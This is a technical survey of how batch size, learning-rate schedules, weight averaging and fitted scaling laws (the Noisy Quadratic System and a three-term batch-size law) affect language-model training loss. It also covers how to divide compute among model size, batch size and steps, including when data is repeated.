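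Adding one example to the batch at time t reduces the noise term in proportion to m(T − t)/b(t)². At the optimum this benefit must be the same at every moment, since otherwise moving examples from one moment to another would lower the loss. The best batch size is therefore proportional to the square root of the kernel:

b(t) ∝ (T − t + 1)^(−(1 − 1/(2q))).

With this schedule, the noise term is about T^(1/q)/D. Balancing it against T^(−s) gives T ∝ D^(q/(1+sq)) and an excess loss that scales as D^(−sq/(1+sq)), the best possible rate for easy tasks.

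For example, with s = 1, q = 2 and a billion examples, training takes a million steps, ignoring constants. The batch starts at about 1,000 examples and reaches only 1,700 halfway through. It grows to about 180,000 when 1,000 steps remain and 32 million at the end. The last sixteenth of the steps uses half of the data.

On a hard task, this formula requires more steps than the data allow, even at the smallest batch size. The best schedule then keeps the batch at its minimum for most of training and raises it only near the end, and the excess loss falls as D^(−s). The growth phase takes a fraction D^(−(1−1/q−s)/(2−1/q)) of the steps. For s = 0.4 and q = 2, this is about a quarter for a billion examples and a sixth for a trillion, so the best point in training to start raising the batch moves later only slowly as the dataset grows.

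In simulated regression with q = 2, SGD with these schedules reached the predicted rates for s = 1 and s = 0.4. It also performed about as well as SGD with a constant batch size and either cosine or warmup-stable-decay learning rates.

That is expected, because learning-rate decay can also reach the same optimum. Wang, Liu and Chen show that the best B/η is proportional to √(m(T − t)[S(t) + σ²]), which gives the formula above once label noise dominates. If the batch is constant, η then falls in proportion to the number of remaining steps raised to the power 2q − 1, which is linear decay to zero when q = 1. Decaying the rate takes 2q times as many steps as growing the batch along the same path, but uses the same data. Batch growth therefore mainly saves training time, if the hardware can process the larger batches in parallel.

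### Switching to a larger batch late

Real training runs change the batch size only a few times, because each change requires reconfiguring the data pipeline and the communication between machines. Wang and colleagues therefore also study a single switch from a small batch B₁ to a larger one, B₂. Using the large batch from the start works best on easy tasks, while switching late works best on hard ones. On hard tasks, the share of data left for the large batch shrinks with the same exponent as the growth phase above.

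Late switching works because the loss quickly catches up with that of a run that used the large batch throughout. At the switch, both runs have covered the same intrinsic time and learned the same signal, so they differ only by their noise floors:

ησ²(1/B₁ − 1/B₂), up to a constant.

After a further intrinsic time δ, this gap has shrunk by a factor of δ^(1−1/q). If the switch comes at time t, the gap becomes small compared with the loss after about a further t^(s/(1−1/q)). Catching up is therefore fast on hard tasks. For s = 0.3, q = 4 and t = 10,000, it takes only about 40 units, whereas the large-batch loss takes thousands of units to change noticeably.

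Switching to a larger batch late in training also saves data. If the batch size doubles after 80% of the steps, the run uses 40% less data than one that takes the same number of steps with the larger batch throughout, and it reaches nearly the same final loss.

Wang and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. They found that when they increased the batch size during training, the loss soon matched that of a run that had used the larger batch from the start. In one run, this happened after each increase as the batch grew from 640 to 1,280, 1,920 and finally 2,560 sequences. Of the switching points they tested with a fixed amount of data, the best was after about 70% of the tokens. When they doubled or quadrupled the batch in their largest models, switching later also gave a lower final loss than switching earlier.

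They also measured how the best switching point changes with the amount of data, using a 50-million-parameter model and 1.3 to 5 billion tokens. The number of tokens left for the large batch closely followed a power law. But the data budget varied only fourfold, and many smooth curves look like a power law over such a short range.

These results are hard to reconcile with the kernel exponents that Wang, Liu and Chen measured. At q = 1 almost no task is hard, so in theory the large batch is best from the start, and the noise gap closes only logarithmically. After 1,000 units with the small batch and another 100 with the large one, about a third of the gap would remain. The optimizer may explain some of the discrepancy, since the kernel measurements come from plain SGD and language models are mostly trained with adaptive methods. Wang and colleagues list adaptive optimizers and learning-rate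 decay as open problems for their theory, though in preliminary runs with cosine decay the loss still approximately caught up. The experiments therefore support the practice of late switching more than the theory's explanation for it.

Many teams raise the batch size earlier than this. In the schedules that Li, Bu and Xu collected, PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, reached its final batch size after about a quarter of its tokens. Chinchilla doubled its batch from 1.5 to 3 million tokens halfway through training. Kimi K2 instead kept its batch constant at 67 million tokens and used a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule.

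### Matching the batch to a decaying learning rate

Most of these models also decay the learning rate, which already reduces late noise. Li, Bu and Xu ask which batch schedule is best once the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps are fixed. They start from an upper bound on the loss of SGD for any convex loss function. In this bound, each step's noise adds a term proportional to η²/B divided by the remaining intrinsic time. They fit the bound's formula to loss curves of a 1-billion-parameter model, and it matches closely after an initial phase, so they treat the bound as an approximate equality.

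Minimizing the noise part for a fixed amount of data gives

B ∝ η/√(remaining intrinsic time).

The bound corresponds to a memory kernel of 1/a, so this formula agrees with the regression theory at q = 1, the value measured for language models. The peak learning rate cancels, so only the shape of the schedule matters. The table gives the best batch size relative to the average, and the noise part in units of the peak η/B times the gradient variance.

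| Learning-rate schedule | Best batch size | Noise, constant batch | Noise, best batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay to zero | Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine decay to zero | Rises from 1 to 1.2, then falls to zero | 1.06 | 1 |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last 10% decaying | Rises from 0.53 to 2.3, then stays constant | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Constant, 10,000 steps | Starts at 0.5 and rises ever faster | 4.6 | 2 |

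A batch schedule therefore helps most when the learning rate leaves a lot of noise late in training. It doesn't help under linear decay, and under cosine decay the batch should shrink at the end of training.

Li, Bu and Xu tested these schedules on a 1-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of Muon. The best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was lower than with a constant batch by 0.8% under cosine decay, 2.5% under warmup-stable-decay and 14.6% under a constant learning rate. These gains follow the predicted order and equal loss reductions of about 0.008, 0.025 and 0.16. Learning-rate decay could probably provide most of the large gain that the batch schedules gave under a constant rate, because both methods remove the same noise late in training.

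In models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with a warmup-stable-decay learning rate, the batch schedule improved compute efficiency by 15% for one model family and 6% for another. These runs used the learning rate and weight decay tuned for the constant batch, so retuning might increase the gain. The advantage disappeared when the whole computation ran in 16-bit precision.

### Why loss curves of different model sizes coincide

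Learning-rate decay also affects how well loss curves from small models predict those of larger ones. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on tokenized images, giving each model its compute-optimal amount of data. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve, divided the rest by its final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all model sizes then nearly coincided, an effect they call scaling collapse.

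For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the Chinchilla law. At the compute optimum, the data term and the size term end in the ratio u : v, where u and v are the exponents for size and data. After a fraction x of training, the data term is x^(−v) times its final value and the size term is unchanged. The normalized loss is therefore

(u x^(−v) + v)/(u + v),

which does not contain the model size.

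Under a decaying rate the curves no longer follow this formula, but they still coincide. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple noise model, in which the loss at any intrinsic time is

gradient-descent loss + (η/4B) × total gradient variance of one example.

The second part is the small-η noise floor derived earlier, evaluated at the current η. This assumes that η changes little in the time it takes for the effect of past noise to decay. Two runs with different schedules have the same gradient-descent loss at the same intrinsic time, so subtracting one loss curve from the other leaves only the difference between their noise terms.

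Qiu and colleagues measured the gradient variance during training and used it to predict the loss curves of decaying runs from those of constant-rate runs. For Adam, they used the variance of the gradient after Adam's rescaling. They replaced the theoretical coefficient of ¼ with a fitted one, and a value of 0.21 worked for all the schedules, model sizes and training lengths they tried on the image data. The prediction leaves out the schedule's effect on the gradient variance itself. This effect was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than the part included, but adding it sometimes made the predictions worse, which they could not explain.

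Finally, the ratio of gradient variance to excess loss was found empirically, for a given schedule, to depend on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. Decay therefore changes the excess loss by the same factor in every model, and curves that coincide under a constant learning rate also coincide under a decaying one.

Regression theory does not predict this pattern when labels are noisy. In that case, the gradient variance should follow the total loss, including the irreducible part, and grow relative to the excess loss as models improve. Qiu and colleagues leave this question open. The pattern may fail in larger models, where the excess loss is a smaller part of the total.

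When the learning rate decayed to zero, the normalized loss curves of different sizes agreed more closely than repeated runs of a single size did. This happens because each run's loss is divided by its own final value. Random fluctuations that persist to the end of the run affect both the loss at a given point and the final loss, so they cancel, leaving only the noise added after that point. The noise model predicts that the remaining spread is proportional to √(η(1 − z)), where η is the learning rate and z is the fraction of intrinsic time completed, and the measurements followed this formula.

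This precision makes the collapse useful for finding badly scaled settings. For the chess models, the compute-optimal amount of data grew as model size to the power 1.02. Raising this exponent to 1.2 barely worsened the final losses but clearly separated the normalized curves. Li, Bu and Xu also found that the curves coincided for four models of 0.4 to 2 billion parameters when the batch size varied during training.

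### Averaging the weights

Noise can also be reduced without changing the learning rate or the batch size. At a constant rate the weights fluctuate around their best values, so the average of the weights over many steps is closer to those values than the final weights are. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, compare the two in the regression model. Their paper is mainly about rounding errors in low-precision training, but it also covers exact arithmetic. For the final weights, they obtain the constant-rate law, with its noise term of σ²η/B. For the average over all steps up to intrinsic time t, the law is

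X ≍ N^(−sq) + t^(−s) + (σ²η/B) × t^(−(1−1/q)).

Both laws, as given here, omit a small amount of noise from the missing features. Averaging reduces the noise floor by the same power of training time as learning-rate decay. With q = 2, η/B = 0.01, σ² = 1 and t = 10,000, the noise term falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constants.

The power 1 − 1/q comes from how long fluctuations last. In a weight of curvature λⱼ, a fluctuation lasts for an intrinsic time of about 1/λⱼ, so a run of length t contains about λⱼt independent fluctuations. Averaging divides their variance by this number. Each learned feature then adds about σ²η/(Bt) to the loss, whatever its curvature. There are t^(1/q) learned features, so together they add about (σ²η/B)t^(−(1 − 1/q)). Flatter directions, where the weights have not had time to fluctuate fully, add a total of the same order.

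Unlike exponential decay, averaging keeps the full intrinsic time of a constant-rate run. But the average includes the poor weights from early in training. For s = 0.4, this raises the signal term by about 40% compared with the final weights, changing its constant but not its exponent. Averaging only the later part of the run would reduce this increase but would remove somewhat less noise.

Wang and Mahoney assume that s is below 1 − 1/q, which limits their analysis to hard tasks. In this range, the averaged noise falls faster than the signal term, so η/B can stay the same at every compute budget. For s = 0.4 and q = 2, a constant learning rate with averaging has the same compute exponent as warmup-stable-decay, 0.267. As q approaches 1, the benefit of averaging becomes only logarithmic, as does the benefit of learning-rate decay.

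Averaging also doesn't require setting the length of the run in advance, which is why Zhang and colleagues used it. Wang and Mahoney's comparison applies to plain SGD with fixed features. Their neural network experiments examine rounding, so they do not show how much averaging lowers the noise term in a language model.

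## Language-model loss laws with a batch-size term, and how to plan a run with them

The theory gives exponents but not constants, and planning a run requires both. Two papers from 2026 fit complete formulas for a language model's loss as a function of model size N, batch size B and number of steps K. Li and Maddison fit a version of the regression model directly to measured losses, and Schaipp extends the Chinchilla law with a separate term for batch size.

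An older law, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), accounted for batch size indirectly. It described the loss in terms of N and K for batches of about 524,000 tokens, then converted the number of steps into the smaller number that a very large batch would need. The conversion used a critical batch size that depended only on the loss, an assumption that later measurements contradict.

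### The Noisy Quadratic System

Li and Maddison's formula, the Noisy Quadratic System, gives the expected loss of SGD on a quadratic loss surface, where a model of size N can move along N directions:

L(N, B, K) = E + Σ_(j>N) Aⱼ + Σ_(j≤N) Aⱼ(1 − ηλⱼ)^(2K) + (η²/2B) Σ_(j≤N) λⱼcⱼ Σ_(k≤K) (1 − ηλⱼ)^(2(K−k)).

Here Aⱼ is the loss that direction j contributes before training, λⱼ is its curvature, and cⱼ is the variance of a single example's gradient along it. Aⱼ falls with the rank j as j^(−(1+sq)), λⱼ as j^(−q), and cⱼ as j^(−ν). The sum over j > N covers the directions the model lacks, so it is the size term. The next sum is the signal term.

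The double sum is the noise term, which adds up what is left of each step's gradient error after the remaining K − k steps. The inner sum is a geometric series, so direction j contributes

ηcⱼ/(2B(2 − ηλⱼ)) × [1 − (1 − ηλⱼ)^(2K)].

This is the noise floor of a single weight times the fraction of that floor that has built up after K steps. The formula leaves out the effect of the current loss on the gradient noise, so every step in it adds the same amount of noise.

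The learning rate only rescales the other constants, so the formula has seven numbers to fit (E, three exponents and three constants of proportionality), compared with five in the Chinchilla law. Li and Maddison replace most of the sum over directions with an integral, which lets them evaluate the formula in under a second for a model of any size and fit it in under five minutes.

Small batches need one more correction. Layer normalization makes a network's output insensitive to the overall scale of the weights that feed into it. If those weights double, their gradient halves, and the halved step is also only half as large relative to the weights. The same learning rate then has a quarter of its former effect. Li and Maddison therefore repeatedly reset the learning rate in their formula to

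η × (starting squared length of the weights)/(current squared length of the weights).

They calculate the weights' expected current length from the same fitted constants, and the starting length is an eighth free parameter. With small batches, gradient noise makes the weights longer, which lowers the effective learning rate and so limits the noise. The uncorrected formula already worked well for large batches.

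### How well it predicts held-out runs

Li and Maddison trained language models of up to 2 billion parameters, similar to the open Pythia models, on web text. They fitted the formula to runs that used at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations and tested it on runs that used up to 6 × 10¹⁹. For comparison, they fitted the Chinchilla law only to runs at the critical batch size, because adding runs at other batch sizes made its predictions worse. They repeated the test on a smaller set of Llama-type models. The table gives the average Huber loss in units of 10⁻⁵. Huber loss gives large errors less weight than squared error does.

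| Runs | Largest compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Noisy Quadratic System | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia type, used for fitting | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Pythia type, model size varied | about 1,000 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia type, batch size varied | about 16 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama type, model size varied | about 6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama type, batch size varied | about 6 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

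The Noisy Quadratic System has a higher error than Chinchilla on the runs used to fit them, but its error hardly changes on much larger models, so overfitting can't explain why it predicts better over long extrapolations. Over shorter ones, where the held-out runs used up to 20 times the compute of the fitted runs, the two laws did about equally well.

The Huber loss used here is roughly 0.001 times the relative error once that error is well above 0.1%, so a value of 2.5 means that the prediction is off by about 2.5% on average, or 0.06 at a language-model loss of 2.5. For the runs with varied batch sizes, the average error is close to 6%, which is more than the difference in loss between a good batch size and one eight times as large in Bergsma and colleagues' sweep. The formula can still rank batch sizes correctly if its errors are similar for neighbouring ones, but it can't predict the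 small loss differences near the optimum.

The formula's main weakness is how it handles the learning rate. In initial experiments, changing the starting learning rate affected the predictions more than it affected real language models. Li and Maddison leave open whether the formula can predict how batch size and learning rate interact. The main runs all started at a learning rate of 0.001, so the fit describes the effect of changing B without retuning η. It probably overstates how much a poor batch size raises the loss when η is retuned.

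The fitted constants are also less trustworthy than the predictions. For the same model family and text, the fitted irreducible loss was 0.45 with Adam and a cosine schedule but 1.12 with SGD at a constant learning rate. A text's irreducible loss should not depend on the optimizer. Both fits give s ≈ 0.2, but q is 0.59 for Adam and 0.70 for SGD.

The fits give ν = 1.5 for Adam and 2.3 for SGD, whereas ν would equal q if gradient noise were aligned with curvature. The fitted values put much more of the noise in steep directions, where training removes it quickly. They also imply memory kernels with exponents of about 1.8 and 2.9, but Wang, Liu and Chen measured exponents close to 1. One possible reason is that, when fitting the main constants, Li and Maddison dropped the runs from their batch-size sweeps in which halving the batch lowered the loss by less than 0.05. The remaining runs in those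 sweeps had batches so large that noise was probably a small part of their loss, so they provide little information about how the noise is distributed.

### The three-term law

Schaipp's law is simpler and describes runs with a tuned learning rate:

L(N, B, K) = E + U/N^u + F/B^f + P/K^p,

with B in tokens. For a fixed amount of data D = BK, a larger batch lowers the batch term F/B^f but raises the step term P/K^p. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives fF/B^f = pP/K^p, and therefore

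B = (fF/(pP))^(1/(f+p)) × D^(p/(f+p)).

At this batch size, both terms fall as D^(−fp/(f+p)), so they combine into a single data term and the law has exactly the Chinchilla form. The best batch size does not depend on N, because N appears only in its own term.

Schaipp fitted the law to the Step Law runs, which cover models of about 60 million to 1.1 billion parameters and batches of 32,000 to 4.2 million tokens. For each combination of N, B and K, he kept only the run with the best learning rate. He held out the largest amount of data for each model size and fitted the law to the other 246 points. The exponents are u = 0.132 for model size, f = 0.139 for batch size and p = 0.182 for steps. They give a best batch size of

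B = 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens,

nearly the same as the Step Law's own 0.58 × D^0.571.

This method uses every run in the fit, including those at poor batch sizes, whereas a direct fit of the best batch size uses only the best run from each sweep. When Schaipp kept two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of N and D, 28% of the runs remained, and the three-term law still gave B = 0.84 × D^0.555. With a single batch size per combination, the exponent dropped to 0.475. The method reduces only the number of batch sizes to test, and each remaining point still requires a learning-rate sweep. The full collection contained roughly 3,000 runs before Schaipp selected the best learning rates.

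The law is much less reliable as a description of the loss itself. Its fitted irreducible loss, E, is practically zero, which is impossible for text, and the other terms are too large to compensate. At 100 billion tokens and the best batch size, the batch term is 0.71 and the step term is 0.54. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on that much data has a total excess loss of only about 0.55. The two fits use different text and tokens, but the batch term alone is clearly too large to measure the loss caused by gradient noise. Penalizing extreme values of E raised it to 0.73 and had little effect on the best batch size.

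Schaipp also fitted the law to the OpenEuroLLM runs. The irreducible loss was again low, at 0.26, and the fitted exponents imply that the best batch size grows as about D^0.69. The law that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted to the same runs has an exponent of 0.46 and includes a weak effect of model size, which the three-term law omits. Separate fits for each model size suggest that this omission also matters for the Step Law runs, where the step exponent fell from 0.28 for the 60-million-parameter model to 0.13 for the largest. However, the single law for all sizes predicted the held-out Step Law runs slightly better than the separate fits did.

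### How the three-term law compares with SGD theory

Schaipp relates the three-term law to a convergence bound with separate terms in 1/√B and 1/√K. The constant-rate law for SGD is connected to the three-term law in a different way. With η tuned, a wide model's excess loss is about D^(−s/(1+s)) at every batch size below the critical one. Above the critical batch size, η stays at its stability limit of about 1, and the excess loss is about K^(−s) + σ²/B.

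Only this second formula has the three-term form, with f = 1 and p = s. In this range the step term is always larger than the batch term, so raising B at fixed D can only increase the loss. If η stayed at its limit for small batches too, the sum would have a minimum near the critical batch size. SGD avoids the increase in loss below that size by lowering η.

Under the three-term law, any target loss has a minimum batch size below which no number of steps is enough, because the batch term F/B^f alone is too large. AdamW sweeps do show higher losses for small batches, even with tuned learning rates, but part of that increase may come from keeping the settings for Adam's running averages fixed. The law therefore describes AdamW as teams commonly use it, and its batch term is not evidence that small batches must do worse.

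The exponents differ even more than the forms. The table uses s = 0.35 for SGD, which is close to the data exponents measured for language models.

| Source of the exponents | Batch exponent f | Step exponent p | Best batch grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD at its largest learning rate | 1 | 0.35 | D^0.26 |
| Convergence bound | 0.5 | 0.5 | D^0.5 |
| Fit to Step Law runs | 0.139 | 0.182 | D^0.57 |
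| Fit to OpenEuroLLM runs | 0.07 | 0.156 | D^0.69 |

The low fitted exponents partly follow from the low irreducible loss. A curve that flattens at E looks like a slow power law if the fit sets E to zero. The growth exponent of the best batch size, p/(f+p), depends only on the ratio of f to p, which may be why it is more stable than either f or p.

The loss formula of Li, Bu and Xu agrees better with SGD theory. For linear learning-rate decay, it gives an excess loss of

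ρ²/(ηK) + η(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B),

where ρ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, |G| is the length of the exact gradient, and tr(Σ) is the total gradient variance of one example. Minimizing over η gives

2ρ√(|G|²/K + tr(Σ)/D).

The first term under the root is negligible for small batches, which leaves a function of D alone, while large batches leave a function of K alone. The transition is at B = tr(Σ)/|G|², the simpler version of McCandlish and colleagues' gradient noise scale. This value is constant in the formula, but measured values grow during training.

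The Noisy Quadratic System tests how N, B and K combine in language models, but the functional scaling law has not been tested this way. Wang and colleagues use a version with no model-size term, and Li and colleagues dropped theirs before fitting because each fit used a single model size.

### Dividing compute among model size, batch size and steps

With compute C = 6NBK, a 1% increase in N, B or K always costs 1% more compute. Under the three-term law, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by about 1% of uU/N^u, and the same holds for the other two terms. At the best allocation these gains must be equal, since otherwise shifting compute from one variable to another would lower the loss:

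uU/N^u = fF/B^f = pP/K^p.

To halve all three terms, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/u), B by 2^(1/f) and K by 2^(1/p). Each variable therefore grows as a power of compute proportional to the inverse of its own loss exponent. With S = 1/u + 1/f + 1/p,

- N ∝ C^(1/(uS))
- B ∝ C^(1/(fS))
- K ∝ C^(1/(pS))

and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/S). A variable with a small loss exponent needs a large increase to make a difference, so it gets more of the additional compute.

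As a check, SGD theory gives u = sq, f = 1 and p = s at the largest learning rate. For s = 0.4 and q = 2, these values give exponents of 0.263 for model size and 0.737 for data, the same as the earlier optimum for a constant learning rate. They also split the data exponent into 0.211 for batch size and 0.526 for steps.

| Exponents used | Model size | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD theory, s = 0.4, q = 2 | C^0.26 | C^0.21 | C^0.53 |
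| Three-term law, Step Law runs | C^0.37 | C^0.36 | C^0.27 |
| Three-term law, OpenEuroLLM runs | C^0.14 | C^0.59 | C^0.27 |

Under the Step Law fit, 1,000 times the compute calls for a model 13 times as large, a batch 12 times as large and 6.5 times as many steps. But the two fits disagree widely about model size, and neither is reliable for choosing it. When Schaipp fitted the ordinary Chinchilla form to the Step Law runs with the best batch sizes, the exponents implied that model size should grow as C^0.67, compared with C^0.37 under the three-term fit. He concludes that the three-term law is not the most reliable way to choose N and D.

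Ajroldi and colleagues found that even the Chinchilla law misjudged the smallest and largest models in these data, because additional data helps a large model more than a small one. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, about 0.41. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the typical error fell from 0.017 to 0.006. The allocation depends only on the sum inside the power, and the fitted exponents give N ∝ C^0.42. This exponent is close to the 0.47 implied by their Chinchilla fit and far from the 0.14 that the three-term law gives for the same runs.

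A safer plan is to choose N and D with a law fitted to those two variables, then use the three-term law only to divide D into batch size and steps. The table shows this plan with the Step Law fit.

| | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size, in tokens | 1.1 million | 4.1 million |
| Number of steps | 89,000 | 242,000 |
| Half to twice the best batch size | 0.56 to 2.2 million | 2.1 to 8.3 million |

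Ten times the data means a batch 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many steps. The values in the trillion-token column are extrapolations well beyond the runs used in the fit.

### How much a different batch size costs

Hardware often determines the batch size, so planning a run also requires an estimate of how much a non-optimal batch size raises the loss. Schaipp found that the three-term law predicts the best batch size well for all amounts of data, but not the loss at very large or very small batch sizes. He therefore fitted a separate curve to each sweep, with one term that falls as a power of the batch size B and another that rises with the same power. Because the two powers are equal, the fitted loss rises by the same amount at twice the best batch size as at half of it.

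He then looked for the batch sizes that raise the loss no more than a 5% cut in compute would. He calculated the allowed increase from the refitted Chinchilla law, as the difference in loss between training on 0.95D tokens and on D tokens. For both collections of runs, the largest acceptable batch was roughly four times the smallest, a range from half to twice the best size. Bergsma and colleagues' runs on 12.1 billion tokens fit this rule. With tuned weight decay, halving the best batch size raised the loss by 0.002 and doubling it raised the loss by 0.007, both within the increase of about 0.008 that the same criterion allows for those runs.

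Under the three-term law, we can express these penalties as lost data, and the result is the same for every D. The next table lists the amount of data that would give the same loss with the best batch size.

| Batch size, relative to the best | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 92% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 10 | 43% |

The last row agrees with the measured critical batch size. In a run on 100 billion tokens, a batch ten times the best size is 11 million tokens, and the run reaches the loss that the best batch would reach with 43 billion. Bergsma and colleagues' hyperbola predicts that a run with a batch of 11 million tokens needs about 104 billion tokens to match a small-batch run on 43 billion. Schaipp also found, as Zhang and colleagues had, that for a given amount of data, the number of steps needed at each batch size hardly changed with model size.

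### Limits on time and memory

With enough machines to process a whole batch in parallel, the time for one step depends mainly on the model, so Li and Maddison measure training time as NK. They measure memory as NB and data as BK. These measures are crude, but they make each limit's effect easy to see. Compute is proportional to NBK, so if a run uses its whole compute budget, a time limit sets a minimum batch size, a memory limit sets a minimum number of steps, and a data limit sets a minimum model size.

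Li and Maddison tested their formula under each of these limits. They fitted it to runs of up to 1.47 × 10¹⁷ operations, then used it to choose N, B and K for a budget of 2.36 × 10¹⁷. In all three cases, the choices were close to the best configurations found by training. This shows that the formula can handle combined limits, but the test budget was only 1.6 times the largest one used for fitting, so the tests don't show whether it can do this for much larger runs.

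The penalty table gives a simple estimate when N and D are already fixed. At 3 seconds per step, the 242,000 steps for a trillion tokens take 8.4 days. Finishing in half the time requires a batch of 8.3 million tokens and raises the loss about as much as losing 7% of the data would. Finishing in a quarter of the time requires 16.5 million tokens, and the increase is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the data. If there are too few machines for the larger batch, gradient accumulation can produce it, but each step then takes longer and the time saving disappears.

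Li, Bu and Xu consider more general costs for runs in which the batch size changes during training. Let one step with batch size B cost f(B), with the learning-rate schedule and number of steps fixed. The best batch size then satisfies

B² f′(B) ∝ η²/(remaining intrinsic time),

where f′(B) is the cost of adding one more token to the batch. If each step has a fixed overhead plus a cost proportional to B, then f′(B) is constant, and the best schedule has the same shape as under a data budget. The overhead only reduces the budget left for data.

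Changing the batch size also requires a new learning rate. When Ajroldi and colleagues tuned the two together in the OpenEuroLLM runs, the best learning rate rose slightly with the amount of data, but at a fixed batch size it fell. The difference probably arises because more data favours a larger batch, which favours a higher rate. A formula for the jointly tuned rate is therefore wrong when hardware fixes the batch size. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a separate formula for this case, and its predictions for the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed well with the learning rates that minimised the smoothed losses.

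They also warn against choosing settings from pilot runs that skip the final learning-rate decay. After decay, the best learning rate was up to four times the best rate before it, and the best batch size was often smaller. Skipping the decay would save a lot of compute, though, because the decay phases took up almost 79% of their total.

### When the data run out

The laws above assume that training data is not repeated. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied training with plentiful compute but limited unique text. She trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same text, which was 1 billion tokens in most experiments, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

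Loss on new text was lowest with batches of 64 sequences, or 0.26 million tokens, for all three model sizes. For the largest model, batches of 64 reached a loss of 2.977 on new text after 20 passes, against a best value of 3.124 for batches of 512. Late in training, batches of 512 had the lower loss on the training text but the higher loss on new text, a sign of overfitting. Batches of 16 also overfitted more than batches of 64, because they allow many more steps. Gradient noise probably acts as regularization here, as it does in the earlier experiments with repeated data.

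Min compares the best batch with two fresh-data laws based on compute, which predict 0.75 and 1.23 million tokens for this run. The three-term law, which is based on the amount of data, gives a closer value of about 0.45 million tokens for the 20 billion tokens the model processed, counting repeats. Repetition therefore favours a smaller batch, but perhaps by a factor of about two rather than three to five.

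Other forms of regularization reduce the penalty for large batches. Min repacked the documents into new sequences before each pass, used the same weights for the model's input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those weights. Together, these changes lowered the best loss to 2.946 with batches of 64 and 3.030 with batches of 512, which cut the gap from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose to 128 sequences. Adding artificial noise to large-batch gradients made training unstable.

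Repeating data also creates a tradeoff between loss and training time, because small batches and many passes require very many steps. Min therefore treats GPUs and time as separate resources. With a deadline of about 8,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a large batch on 64 GPUs, since a larger batch processes more text in each step. With 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs gave a lower loss. Using every available GPU to enlarge the batch can therefore raise the loss even when the deadline is fixed.

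Additional GPUs can instead shorten each step at the same batch size, for example by giving each GPU fewer sequences or a smaller part of the model. In Min's simulations, eight times as many GPUs made training 2.7 times faster for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.75 times faster for a 70-billion-parameter model. With more GPUs than that, communication between them cancelled further gains for the larger model.

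Min's most extreme example is a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens. Her fits suggest 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. She presents the figure only as an illustration, because it extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained on at most 3 billion unique tokens. A single pass over the same text with the three-term law's batch of about 15 million tokens would need roughly 660,000 steps, or 16 days at the same time per step.
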